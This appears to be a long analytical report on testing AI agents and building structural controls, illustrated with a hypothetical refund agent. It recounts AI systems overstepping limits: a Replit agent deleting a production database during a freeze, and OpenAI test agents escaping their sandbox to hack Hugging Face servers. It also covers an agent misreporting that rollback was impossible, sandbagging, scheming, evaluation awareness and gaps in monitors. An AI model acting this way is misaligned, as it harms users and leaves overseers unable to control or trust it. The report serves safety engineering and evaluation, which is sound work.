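Li and colleagues also classified 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour by how they test. In 34 of them the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a real environment, and in 26 it has only a fixed, limited set of tools. Four run real tools inside isolated containers, and one runs the agent on live systems. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks, many of them for plain chatbots, and found that 68% use single-turn tests. Such tests can't show how the refund agent will handle customers who argue, change their story and come back the next day.

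Testing agents in a sandbox keeps their mistakes from reaching real bank accounts and puts every model under the same conditions, but a restricted test can make an agent look safer than it is. Li and colleagues describe WASP, a benchmark for web agents in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's creators call "security by incompetence". A more capable agent that was just as easy to mislead would do more damage. Li and colleagues also note that nobody has validated these benchmarks' results against data on real incidents.

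Realistic cases can still give the wrong overall rate if they come in the wrong proportions. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that request is in real use:

expected failures per request = failure rate on that kind of request × its share of real requests

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the expected failures differ about sixfold, at roughly 1 per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 for hate. The same calculation applies to the shop if its agent pays, say, 2% of fraudulent requests. If 0.5% of requests are fraudulent, the agent will make 10 wrong payments a year. If more people learn that it can be defrauded and the share rises to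 10%, it will make 200, twice the promised limit, even though neither the agent nor its test score has changed.

Tests that ask a model what it would do, without letting it act, are the furthest from real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are unlikely to predict what agents do. A questionnaire usually describes a situation in a few sentences and offers a choice of actions. An agent instead receives a stream of messages, files and tool results, and may have to spot the morally important fact itself. It puts together its own sequence of actions and adapts as results come in. Its harness also changes how the model reasons, for example by adding plans and a memory.

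Almost any model would answer no if asked in a questionnaire whether it would refund the same parcel twice. When the refund agent is in use, the first refund may appear halfway down a long record under another order number, while the customer pleads for help. The agent can then refund the parcel again without ever being asked that question directly.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary, and answers and actions may still agree for some models and hazards. Anyone who uses a questionnaire to support a claim about an agent would have to demonstrate that agreement. Most of this objection doesn't apply to benchmarks that let an agent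 act, though results from one harness may not carry over to another.

### Models that recognise a test

The shop learns little from even well-chosen cases if evaluation awareness makes the model more careful in tests than with real customers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

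Suppose a model suspects a test in a share w of the test cases. It fails at a rate f₁ when it is suspicious and f₂ when it is not. The test then measures

w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₂

If real customers rarely make the model suspicious, the shop needs to know f₂. With w at 0.8, only 200 of its 1,000 test cases provide direct evidence about f₂. By the rule for clean runs, 200 clean cases cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1.5%, or about 1,500 wrong payments a year. To get 3,000 cases that arouse no suspicion, the shop would have to run 15,000 tests and know which ones the model had taken for real. Those cases may also be unusual in other ways.

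The 80% figure may overstate the problem for the shop, because safety evaluations often involve contrived dilemmas, while a question about a lost parcel looks ordinary. A model's suspicion that it is being tested also does not undermine the inference from test results to real use if the model behaves the same with or without that suspicion, or if it is just as suspicious of real customers.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that a model's covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed its awareness of being in a test and decreased when they added that awareness. This is more persuasive than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It shows the direction of the effect but not its size for a refund agent.

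Testers cannot rely on models to mention that they suspect a test. In the AISI tests that IAPS cites, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than its predecessor but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for the earlier model. A search of the shop's transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would therefore find only a small share of the cases in which the model suspected one.

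Awareness can also distort tests of what a model can do. A model may "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a misaligned model could do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. If a model did this, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities would be falsely reassuring.

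The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It accepts that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to look for unspoken awareness and to steer the model's internal activity directly during tests. A shop that rents its model has no such access. After launch, it can instead audit a sample of real cases, which record the behaviour it wants to know about.

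### Which system a score belongs to

The chemistry experiments showed that changing the harness can greatly alter a model's results, but much smaller changes can matter too. Li and colleagues cite a study of scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its operators' wishes. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. In another study they cite, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% when a central agent directed several others. A shop that split its refund agent into a supervisor and two assistants could not assume that the single agent's result still applied, even if all three ran on the same model.

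The wording and format of a test can also affect how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an established collection of test results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. They attribute the difference mainly to formatting, because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. The comparison covers just three models, so the figures are rough.

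An agent's behavior can even change during a conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses replace the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting", and they found no benchmark that tests for this. They also cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the model's input passed 100,000 tokens (the small units of text that models read). The refund agent may pass every short test case and then stop following its refund policy in the second hour of a dispute.

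Yu and colleagues recommend recording much more than the model's name, so that results stay tied to the right system. They would have testers record details including the date of access, the exact service used to reach the model, its numerical precision, its sampling settings, the full text of its instructions and the version of any grading model. With good records, the shop can notice that something has changed, but it cannot stop a supplier from changing it. Wang and colleagues logged their runs in detail and still could not fully identify the models they reached through suppliers' services, so nobody can be sure of repeating those runs on identical systems.

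### What testers can repair

Several of these weaknesses have partial remedies. Kirgis and colleagues argue for log analysis, the systematic study of a run's inputs, the agent's actions and the outputs. They tried it on the airline part of τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers under a company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models judge from the logs whether the failures were fair, and then checked the tasks by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed: nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to pass five times out of five was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the sound tasks, so the agents passed almost none of the flawed tasks consistently.

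This procedure was better suited to finding scores that were too low than scores that were too high. It started from tasks that agents failed, so it could easily miss a flawed task that lets a bad agent pass. Such flaws matter most for a safety claim, and finding them requires reading the logs of successful runs.

The logs also contained information missing from the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference matters more than the overall score to a shop choosing between the two.

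Log analysis mainly improves internal validity, but it also helps with external validity when it uncovers weaknesses that real customers would exploit. One objection is that a well-designed benchmark would not need log analysis. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A second objection is that the language models reading the logs also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that people should check a sample of the labels.

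Logs cannot show that a model suspected it was being tested if the model never expressed that suspicion. In AISI's hacking tests, models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Even a careful reading of the logs therefore cannot settle whether the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use.

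Matched cases address a different weakness, that an agent can avoid every wrong payment by refusing everything. For each request the shop should refuse, testers write a near-identical one it should pay. In one version the courier's record says the parcel is lost, and in the other it says the customer signed for it. An agent can get both right only by using the fact that distinguishes them. The result fits in a confusion matrix, a table that sets what the agent did against what it should have done. Suppose the shop tests 500 such pairs:

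| | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refund owed | 480 | 20 |
| Refund not owed | 0 | 500 |

An agent that refused everyone would have the same bottom row, but its top row would be 0 and 500. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full matrix so that readers can calculate whichever score suits their purpose and see at once if a system gives the same answer every time. Most agent benchmarks do not collect the data needed for such a matrix. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues classified, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, and just one explicitly tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests.

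The matrix also helps the shop get more from its tests. Suppose the agent can pay wrongly only when no refund is owed, and that this is true of 5% of real requests, or 5,000 a year. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about 50 where no refund is owed. Even if the agent refused all 50, it could still be paying up to 5.8% of these requests, or about 290 a year. The matched test includes 500 of them, so a clean result lowers the limit to 0.6%, or about 30 a year. That would support the manager's promise with far fewer runs than the 3,000 clean ones a random sample would need.

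The improvement depends on knowing the 5% figure and on the invented requests being as hard to see through as real ones. Matched cases and confusion matrices therefore clarify what a score measures, but they do not make the test more like real use. A model can recognise a matched case as a test as easily as it can any other test case.

Finally, testers can report whether their records are good enough to reconstruct a run. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, points out that two evaluations may report the same result even if one recorded the agent's actions, its permissions and the policy in force, and the other recorded little more than whether the agent succeeded. He proposes scoring the records from 0 to 1. In a small demonstration on existing data, four sets of records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. Such a score would help a reviewer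 check the grading and confirm which system was tested, but it would not measure whether the test cases resembled real ones.

Better records could eventually help detect evaluation awareness too. Solozobov describes replaying a recorded decision with one condition changed, such as removing the cues that suggest a test. If the refund agent refused a payment in the original run but made it without those cues, the shop would have direct evidence that its test results don't reliably predict how the agent behaves in real use. None of the records he scored contained enough information for such a replay.

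## Structural controls and what they can promise

A payment service that rejects every refund larger than the order's price does so whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. A control is structural in this sense if its limit would hold even if the model decided to exceed it.

An engineer can identify the structural controls by imagining the model replaced with a program that always requests the most damaging action available. The structural controls are the ones that would still stop that program.

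### Rules and limits

An instruction in the prompt fails this test. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the project was also under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

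Lemkin's instruction was a rule about what the agent should do. Whatever form the freeze took, nothing outside the model blocked the deletion. A database login without permission to delete anything would have been a limit. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database (the one the live service runs on) and wrote that this "should never be possible".

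Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, so that an agent that ignores the same instruction can destroy only the development database. It also announced a planning-only mode, which would pass the test if the harness withheld every tool that makes changes, but fail if the harness only asked the model to plan.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not undo the damage. He then recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. People who rely on a control should learn how it works from the documentation or by trying it, since the agent may describe it wrongly.

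### Controls that partly pass

Trained refusal is usually more dependable than an instruction, but it still depends on the model's behavior, so a developer can only estimate how often it will fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on evaluations and observations in narrower settings. A claim based on trained refusal therefore needs the same five premises as any other claim based on tests.

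A second model that filters the agent's requests is a harder case. It runs outside the agent's model, so the agent cannot overrule it, but whether it blocks a particular request depends on its own judgement. The shop can promise structurally that no refund goes out without the filter's approval, but not that the filter will recognise a wrong refund. Suppose the agent would request 300 wrong payments a year and the filter caught 90% of wrong requests in tests. About 30 would get through, provided that next year's wrong requests resemble those in the tests. That may not hold if a fraudster looks for wording that fools both models.

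The main issue with human approval is who decides when to ask for it, because the approval step is only another instruction if the model decides. The harness can instead hold every refund above $200 until a clerk approves it. That makes the pause structural, but the decision still depends on the clerk's judgement. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of the case may approve whatever the agent recommends, so the screen should also show the order record.

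A spending cap counts as a structural control only if the payment service tracks spending and blocks payments that would exceed the cap, and the agent can't change the cap. Stating a budget in the prompt isn't enough. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how Codex, the company's harness for programming agents, guards against an agent editing Codex's settings. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's project, but the folder that holds those settings is read-only.

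The cap must also cover every way money can leave. If the agent has another tool that issues store credit, a cap on card refunds does not limit that tool. The general principle, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that every request must pass through the check.

### The main kinds of control

Some structural controls stop a harmful action before it happens. Others don't prevent it but limit its size or duration, or let people undo it.

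| Control | What it bounds | Example for a shop | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | What the agent can reach | It can read orders but not change prices | Prevents |
| Separated environments | Which systems a mistake can damage | New versions run on a copy of the order database | Prevents |
| Checks on tool calls | Which requests go through | No refund above the order's price | Prevents |
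| Network limits | Where the agent can send data | It can contact only the shop's own services | Prevents |
| Approval gates | What it can do alone | A clerk approves large refunds | Prevents, if the clerk notices |
| Caps on rate and value | How much harm can build up | A daily limit on refunds | Limits |
| Shutdown | How long it can keep acting | A switch cuts it off from the payment service | Limits |
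| Reversibility | How long the harm lasts | Staff can restore the order database from a backup | Undoes |

The last column depends on which harm the claim is about. A daily cap of $5,000 prevents a loss of $6,000 in one day, but it only limits the loss from a series of small wrong payments.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when no task needs them. Even minimal permissions can leave an agent with a lot of power. ElBendary's *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) contrasts least privilege with "least agency", which limits what an agent may decide and requires someone or something else to verify the decision before it takes effect. For example,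 a refund agent that can use only the refund tool has few privileges, but it has a lot of agency if it can settle every claim alone.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three levels of separation for the company's training systems. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine isolates them from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A program that gets out of one level still has to get past the others.

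Network limits can prevent a leak even when the agent has already read something it shouldn't have. By default, Codex has no network access but can read most files on the user's computer, because programming tools depend on files all over the machine. Some of those files may contain passwords or access keys, which Codex can't upload directly without a network connection. It also can't download software its task needs. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem in training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents can practise browsing without visiting live sites.

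The value of a shutdown control depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" at OpenAI that can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch. In August 2026, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so nearly all of the delay on that timetable comes before the order.

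The amount an agent can lose before it stops is

loss = refunds per second × dollars per refund × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose an automated attack gets the shop's agent to pay one $200 refund every second. The shop loses $7,000 in 35 seconds. If staff take an hour to notice, it loses $720,000 before anyone orders a shutdown. A $5,000 daily cap stops the refunds after 25 payments, or 25 seconds, even if all the staff are asleep. The shop still needs a way to shut the agent down, because a cap on refunds won't stop it from sending customers' addresses to strangers.

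Reversibility also has gaps. A backup can restore a deleted database, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address the agent has already emailed to someone. The backup also helps only if the agent cannot delete it, which again depends on least privilege.

### How many rules a program can enforce

A shop that wants to replace instructions with limits needs to know how many of its rules a program can check. Hong, She and colleagues studied this in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (April 2026). They call a check a symbolic guardrail when ordinary program code applies a fixed rule. A neural guardrail relies on a model's judgement instead.

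They first looked for usable rules in 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. In 49 of these, the agent received no safety instructions and was expected to use common sense. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as not sharing "private" information, without defining "private". Only seven stated rules precise enough to check against a record of the agent's actions, and in two of those the rules applied only to single tasks. The other five of these seven all tested agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. A fixed set of tools and tasks makes it much easier to list in advance what an agent must not do.

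The researchers then examined the rules for three narrow agents, an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They considered six kinds of check, which they illustrate with an airline:

- Before cancelling a ticket, the program verifies that it belongs to the customer who is asking (API validation).
- The program rejects any output that is neither a valid request to a tool nor a message to the customer (schema constraint).
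- No other tool works until the customer has proved who they are (temporal logic).
- Information about other passengers never reaches the agent (information flow).
- The program, not the model, asks the customer to confirm a cancellation (user confirmation).
- After a cancellation, the customer sees a fixed summary instead of one the model wrote (response template).

These checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Simple checks, most often API validation, were enough for 88 of the 93 (95%). The other five needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more work to build.

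In the benchmark, the airline's rule against cancelling a flight the passenger has already taken appears only in the prompt. The cancellation tool carries out whatever the agent requests, so a persuasive passenger could get a refund for a completed trip. A program could prevent this by checking whether the flight has departed. Similarly, a check on the contract's end date would have blocked all 30 cases in Huang's study where the phone-company agent restored a line with an expired contract.

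The 74% figure is a share of rules, not of risk, so one rule that no program can check might account for most of the harm. The share also varies between agents. It was 17 of 18 requirements for the car assistant, 42 of 51 for the airline agent, and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. The medical benchmark came without safety rules, so Hong and colleagues had language models generate them, and those rules may differ from what a hospital would write. Without the medical assistant, the share rises to 86%. Hong and colleagues consider their overall figure a conservative lower bound, since other engineers might find checks they missed. But three agents are too few to predict the share for a new one.

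### Whether limits make agents less useful

Hong and colleagues tested whether limits would make an agent fail at legitimate work. They ran each agent with the full rules in its prompt, then again with the same prompt and the enforceable rules also built into its tools. In the runs without enforcement, the checks silently recorded violations without blocking anything.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, rules in prompt only | Task success, rules in prompt only | Task success with checks added |
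|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks switched on, violations of these rules fell to zero. This follows from the design, because the same checks that define a violation also block it. Without the checks, the medical assistant broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate it. The violation rates without checks were measured on models that are now old, and current models would probably break fewer rules.

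Task success is the more informative result, since the design didn't guarantee that it would hold up. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical assistants but not for the airline assistant, where GPT-5's gain was one task out of 50. The medical gain also shrinks to three points, which is not significant, when compared with the benchmark's original design, where the agent writes its own requests to the records system. So the experiment is good evidence that simple checks don't badly damage an agent's usefulness, but weaker evidence that they generally improve it.

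Hong and colleagues suggest that the improvement occurs because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining which rule it broke, and can then try something permitted. Without the check, it would have finished the task wrongly.

The same persistence could defeat a badly designed limit. Suppose the payment service holds any single refund above $200 for approval. An agent trying to refund $300 might respond to the error by requesting two refunds of $150, perhaps because a fraudster suggested it. The shop can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total refunded on an order.

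### The refund agent's limits

The shop builds four limits into its payment service, outside the model:

1. Total refunds on an order never exceed its price.
2. Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.
3. If a refund would take the total for an order above $200, a person has to approve it.
4. If a refund without such approval would take the day's total of unapproved refunds above $5,000, the service refuses it.

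Even if the most damaging program imaginable replaced the model, it could give away at most $5,000 a day without a person's help, or $1,825,000 a year. It couldn't pay any customer more than they spent, and it would need at least 25 orders to use up a day's allowance. A thief who breaks into an account can't divert a refund to another card, because the money goes back to whoever paid. Someone who defrauds the agent without a clerk's approval can at most get their own purchases for free, up to $200 an order.

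The manager can state all of this without knowing how often the model makes mistakes. It holds for release 5 as well as release 4, even if a fraudster uses a trick nobody has tested. But it depends on the payment service working as designed, which needs its own evidence. The yearly maximum is also far more than the shop would normally expect to lose, so the owners will also want a realistic estimate of the remaining risk.

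Suppose, though, that a customer receives a $40 jumper but tells the agent that it never arrived, and the agent believes the story and refunds the $40. The refund is wrong, but it passes all four checks: it doesn't exceed the order's price, goes to the original card, needs no approval and fits within the daily total.

The manager's promise was about the number of wrong payments, and the limits restrict their value. The agent handles about 274 cases a day. If it made a wrong payment in every one of them, it would still stay under the cap as long as the payments averaged no more than about $18. So the limits by themselves can't support a promise of at most 100 wrong payments a year. That promise still depends on tests of the agent's judgement. The manager could make two separate claims instead:

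> The payment service will not pay more than $5,000 a day in refunds that no person has approved. Within that limit, release 4 will make a wrong payment in at most 100 of the 100,000 cases it handles over the next twelve months.

The first sentence rests on the payment service, and the second on evidence about how the agent behaves.

Refunds above $200 are another gap, because they don't count towards the daily cap once a clerk has approved them. A careless clerk could approve $20,000 of wrong refunds in a day. The shop could close this gap with a second cap on approved refunds. The four limits also don't prevent harms that involve no payment, such as disclosing an address or promising a customer money the shop will never send.

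The cap can do some harm, because it counts correct refunds along with wrong ones. In the busy weeks after a holiday, the agent might reach $5,000 by lunchtime and leave honest customers waiting. A fraudster could cause the same delay by using up the allowance in the morning. Raising the cap would shorten the wait but increase the shop's maximum loss, so the owners have to decide how much delay they will accept.

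### Judgement that no rule can replace

The shop could add a rule to block the false claim about the jumper, such as refunding a missing parcel only when the courier's record shows that it was lost. But couriers sometimes leave a parcel at the wrong house and record it as delivered, so the rule would deny refunds to honest customers as well as liars. Telling them apart means weighing the customer's story, their past orders and perhaps a photograph of the doorstep. A critic of structural controls can reasonably say that the shop bought an agent to make such judgements, and that an agent limited to what fixed rules can verify would be little better than a web form.

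Hong and colleagues' results partly support this objection. The 33 requirements that their checks could not enforce concerned tone, forbade made-up information, required the agent to follow steps in order, or called for common sense. Under one airline rule, the agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program can't reliably tell whether "this has ruined my holiday, what will you do about it?" counts as asking. The researchers suggest a cruder version that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". This version is enforceable by a program, but would turn away many customers with good claims who word them differently.

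ElBendary proposes dividing the work between fixed programs and models. Fixed programs check things that have a definite form, such as the fields in a request and the order of steps. Models interpret free text and raise warnings, but a fixed program makes the final check before an action. ElBendary supports this design with argument and a case study on screening job applications, so it is a proposal rather than a tested result. It also does not solve the problem of the false claim about the jumper, because that request meets every formal requirement and only the story is untrue.

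The problem is worse for agents with broader powers, because one permitted action can do a great deal of damage. OpenAI gives the example of Codex, which is allowed to edit files inside the user's project, including copies of other people's software that the project uses. The agent could add malicious instructions to a copy of Prettier, a program that formats code, and the usual tool for reviewing changes might not show the edit. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever they save a file, the next save would run those instructions outside the sandbox, even though the agent had not broken any limit. OpenAI therefore relies on training to make the model use its access as the user intends.

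The objection is right that limits can't make an agent judge well, but they can be useful without doing so. The $5,000 cap limits the total cost of the agent's bad decisions, whether or not customers are telling the truth. The agent can use its discretion freely on claims below $200. A manager does much the same when letting a new clerk settle small claims alone.

This answer is strongest when harm accumulates in small amounts, as with refunds. It is much weaker for Codex, because limiting which files the agent can edit does little to limit the later effects of a malicious edit. A reviewer would need to find and close each route from a permitted edit to serious damage, for example by keeping installed software read-only. Each limit also blocks some legitimate work. Hong and colleagues therefore see more promise in narrow agents for businesses that can't tolerate a serious mistake. None of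 the 55 general-purpose benchmarks they reviewed had checkable rules that applied to the agent across all its tasks.

### Limits as access widens

OpenAI changes which protections it relies on as a model moves from research to use by its staff, and then to the public. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Staff then use the model for practical work that may need the wider internet, internal messages and company code. A tight sandbox would make much of that work impossible. OpenAI says that system-level controls and alignment (how far the model behaves as its developers intend) become more important as access widens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company then concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

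A simple calculation shows why alignment matters more with wider access. Let q be the chance that, on a given day, a fraudster finds a way to make the refund agent request whatever they like. Let L be the most the agent can pay without approval in a day. The shop's expected daily loss from such attacks is then at most

q × L

An agent that can do more has to behave better for the risk to stay the same. If q is 1% and L is $5,000, the expected loss is at most $50 a day. If the shop starts selling furniture and raises the cap to $50,000, the bound rises to $500, and the shop would have to reduce q to 0.1% to bring it back to $50. Alignment can help reduce q by making the model harder to manipulate.

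The limit holds even if the estimate of q is wrong. The shop can only infer q from tests and experience, and a new trick could suddenly raise it. If q is actually 10% instead of 1%, the expected loss is ten times what the shop believed, but the most it can lose in one day is still L, so the owners can decide in advance whether the business could survive that loss.

A company whose agents read internal messages and change its code has a harder time using this argument. Its limits on the agents may still rule out particular actions, such as deleting a production database. But the harm from a leaked secret or a hidden flaw in its code has no natural maximum, so there may be no credible figure for L. The company then has to rely more on how the model behaves, and therefore on the kind of evidence that tests provide.

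## The evidence needed to show that a control holds

The manager wants to promise that the refund agent can never give away more than $5,000 a day without a person's approval. That promise is only as good as the cap in the payment service. Five premises lead from any control to a claim of safety:

1. The control lies on every path to the harm.
2. It works as its designers intended.
3. It withstands the agent it limits.
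4. It does not fail together with the other controls.
5. It stays in place.

A claim that depends on a single control does not need the premise about joint failure, but it does need the other four. The shop's 1,000 clean test cases provide almost no evidence for any of those four, because a well-behaved agent rarely tries to exceed its limits.

### Finding every path to the harm

Path analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. An engineer at the shop would list every account, key and program that can move money out, then check whether each one goes through the cap. The list might include an old script that staff once used for bulk refunds. If the agent can run that script, the promise can be false even though the cap works.

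Anthropic runs blocking classifiers, programs that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic overlooked traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, so the classifiers did not run on any of it. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted, had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The internal setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody could find the gap by reading the logs.

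Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That is probably right, though the conclusion depends heavily on one model's ability to recognise a dangerous conversation.

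The classifiers had not malfunctioned. Even if Anthropic had measured exactly how often they caught dangerous requests, the figure would not have applied to those 133 million exchanges. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suspects that people who say they got around the classifiers often mean that they literally bypassed them, without finding any wording that defeats them.

Coverage can matter more than quality. The share of dangerous requests that a classifier stops is

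share it checks × share of those it catches

A classifier that checks 90% of dangerous requests and catches 99% of those it checks stops about 89% overall. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while checking the other 10% of dangerous requests would add almost ten. The benefit of full coverage may be even larger, because people with bad intentions look for requests that go unchecked.

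An engineer can only list the paths that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, did not treat the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely than before that there are other gaps it doesn't know about. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring also missed some training and other runs in which models used tools, because the company had concentrated it on the work it considered riskiest.

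Simple counting can reveal a path that nobody listed. Each morning the shop can compare the refunds on its bank statement with those in the payment service's log. A refund that appears only on the bank statement must have been made by another route. Similarly, Anthropic could have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked.

Designers can also leave fewer paths to check. The shop could give the bank's access key only to the payment service, so that the old script stops working. OpenAI did something similar with Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the engine that runs the models needs Control Room's permission before it produces an answer. OpenAI still checks continuously for models running outside the system.

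### Checking the code

The shop's cap is simple enough for an engineer to prove that it works. Let T be the total that the service has paid today without approval, which starts at 0. When the agent requests a refund of *a* dollars, the service pays it only if

T + a ≤ 5,000

and then adds *a* to T. If T was at most 5,000 before the request, it is still at most 5,000 afterwards, whether the service paid or refused. The same is true of the next request and the one after that, so T never exceeds 5,000 however many requests the agent sends. No number of clean test runs could establish this.

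The proof assumes that the service handles one request at a time. Suppose T is $4,900 and ten requests for $100 arrive at once. If the service checks all ten before it records any payment, every request passes and the day's total reaches $5,900. A test that sends requests one by one would not reveal the fault, but a reviewer can find it by asking what could happen between checking a request and recording the payment. The engineer can fix it by combining the check and the recording into a single step that no other request can interrupt.

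Even a correct proof only shows that the code meets its specification, which may differ from what the owners think they were promised. If T returns to zero at midnight, the agent can pay out $5,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $5,000 two minutes later. The cap has worked as specified, but an owner who took "a day" to mean any 24 hours would have underestimated the maximum loss by half. The proof also depends on the database storing T correctly and the bank never carrying out an instruction twice. Ordinary tests are a better way to check these assumptions. For example, an engineer can cut the connection in the middle of a payment and see whether the service pays again.

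Few controls are this simple. A sandbox usually depends on an operating system with millions of lines of code, more than a reviewer can read. Its developers can prove some properties of some parts, but to test the whole they mostly have to attack it and see whether it holds.

### Agents that attack their limits

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means having skilled people or AI agents try to break through a control. A control needs more of this testing when the agent can do more. The refund agent can send the payment service only an order number and an amount, so it has very little to attack with. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can search for flaws in everything around it.

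A control designed to contain an agent can fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026 while testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it had designed the test environment to isolate the models, restrict their direct network access and flag suspicious behaviour. The boundary failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

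OpenAI stopped the evaluation and shut down the research model that was mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company no longer relies on sandboxing alone. It has redesigned its network controls so that a single breach should not give an agent unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks.

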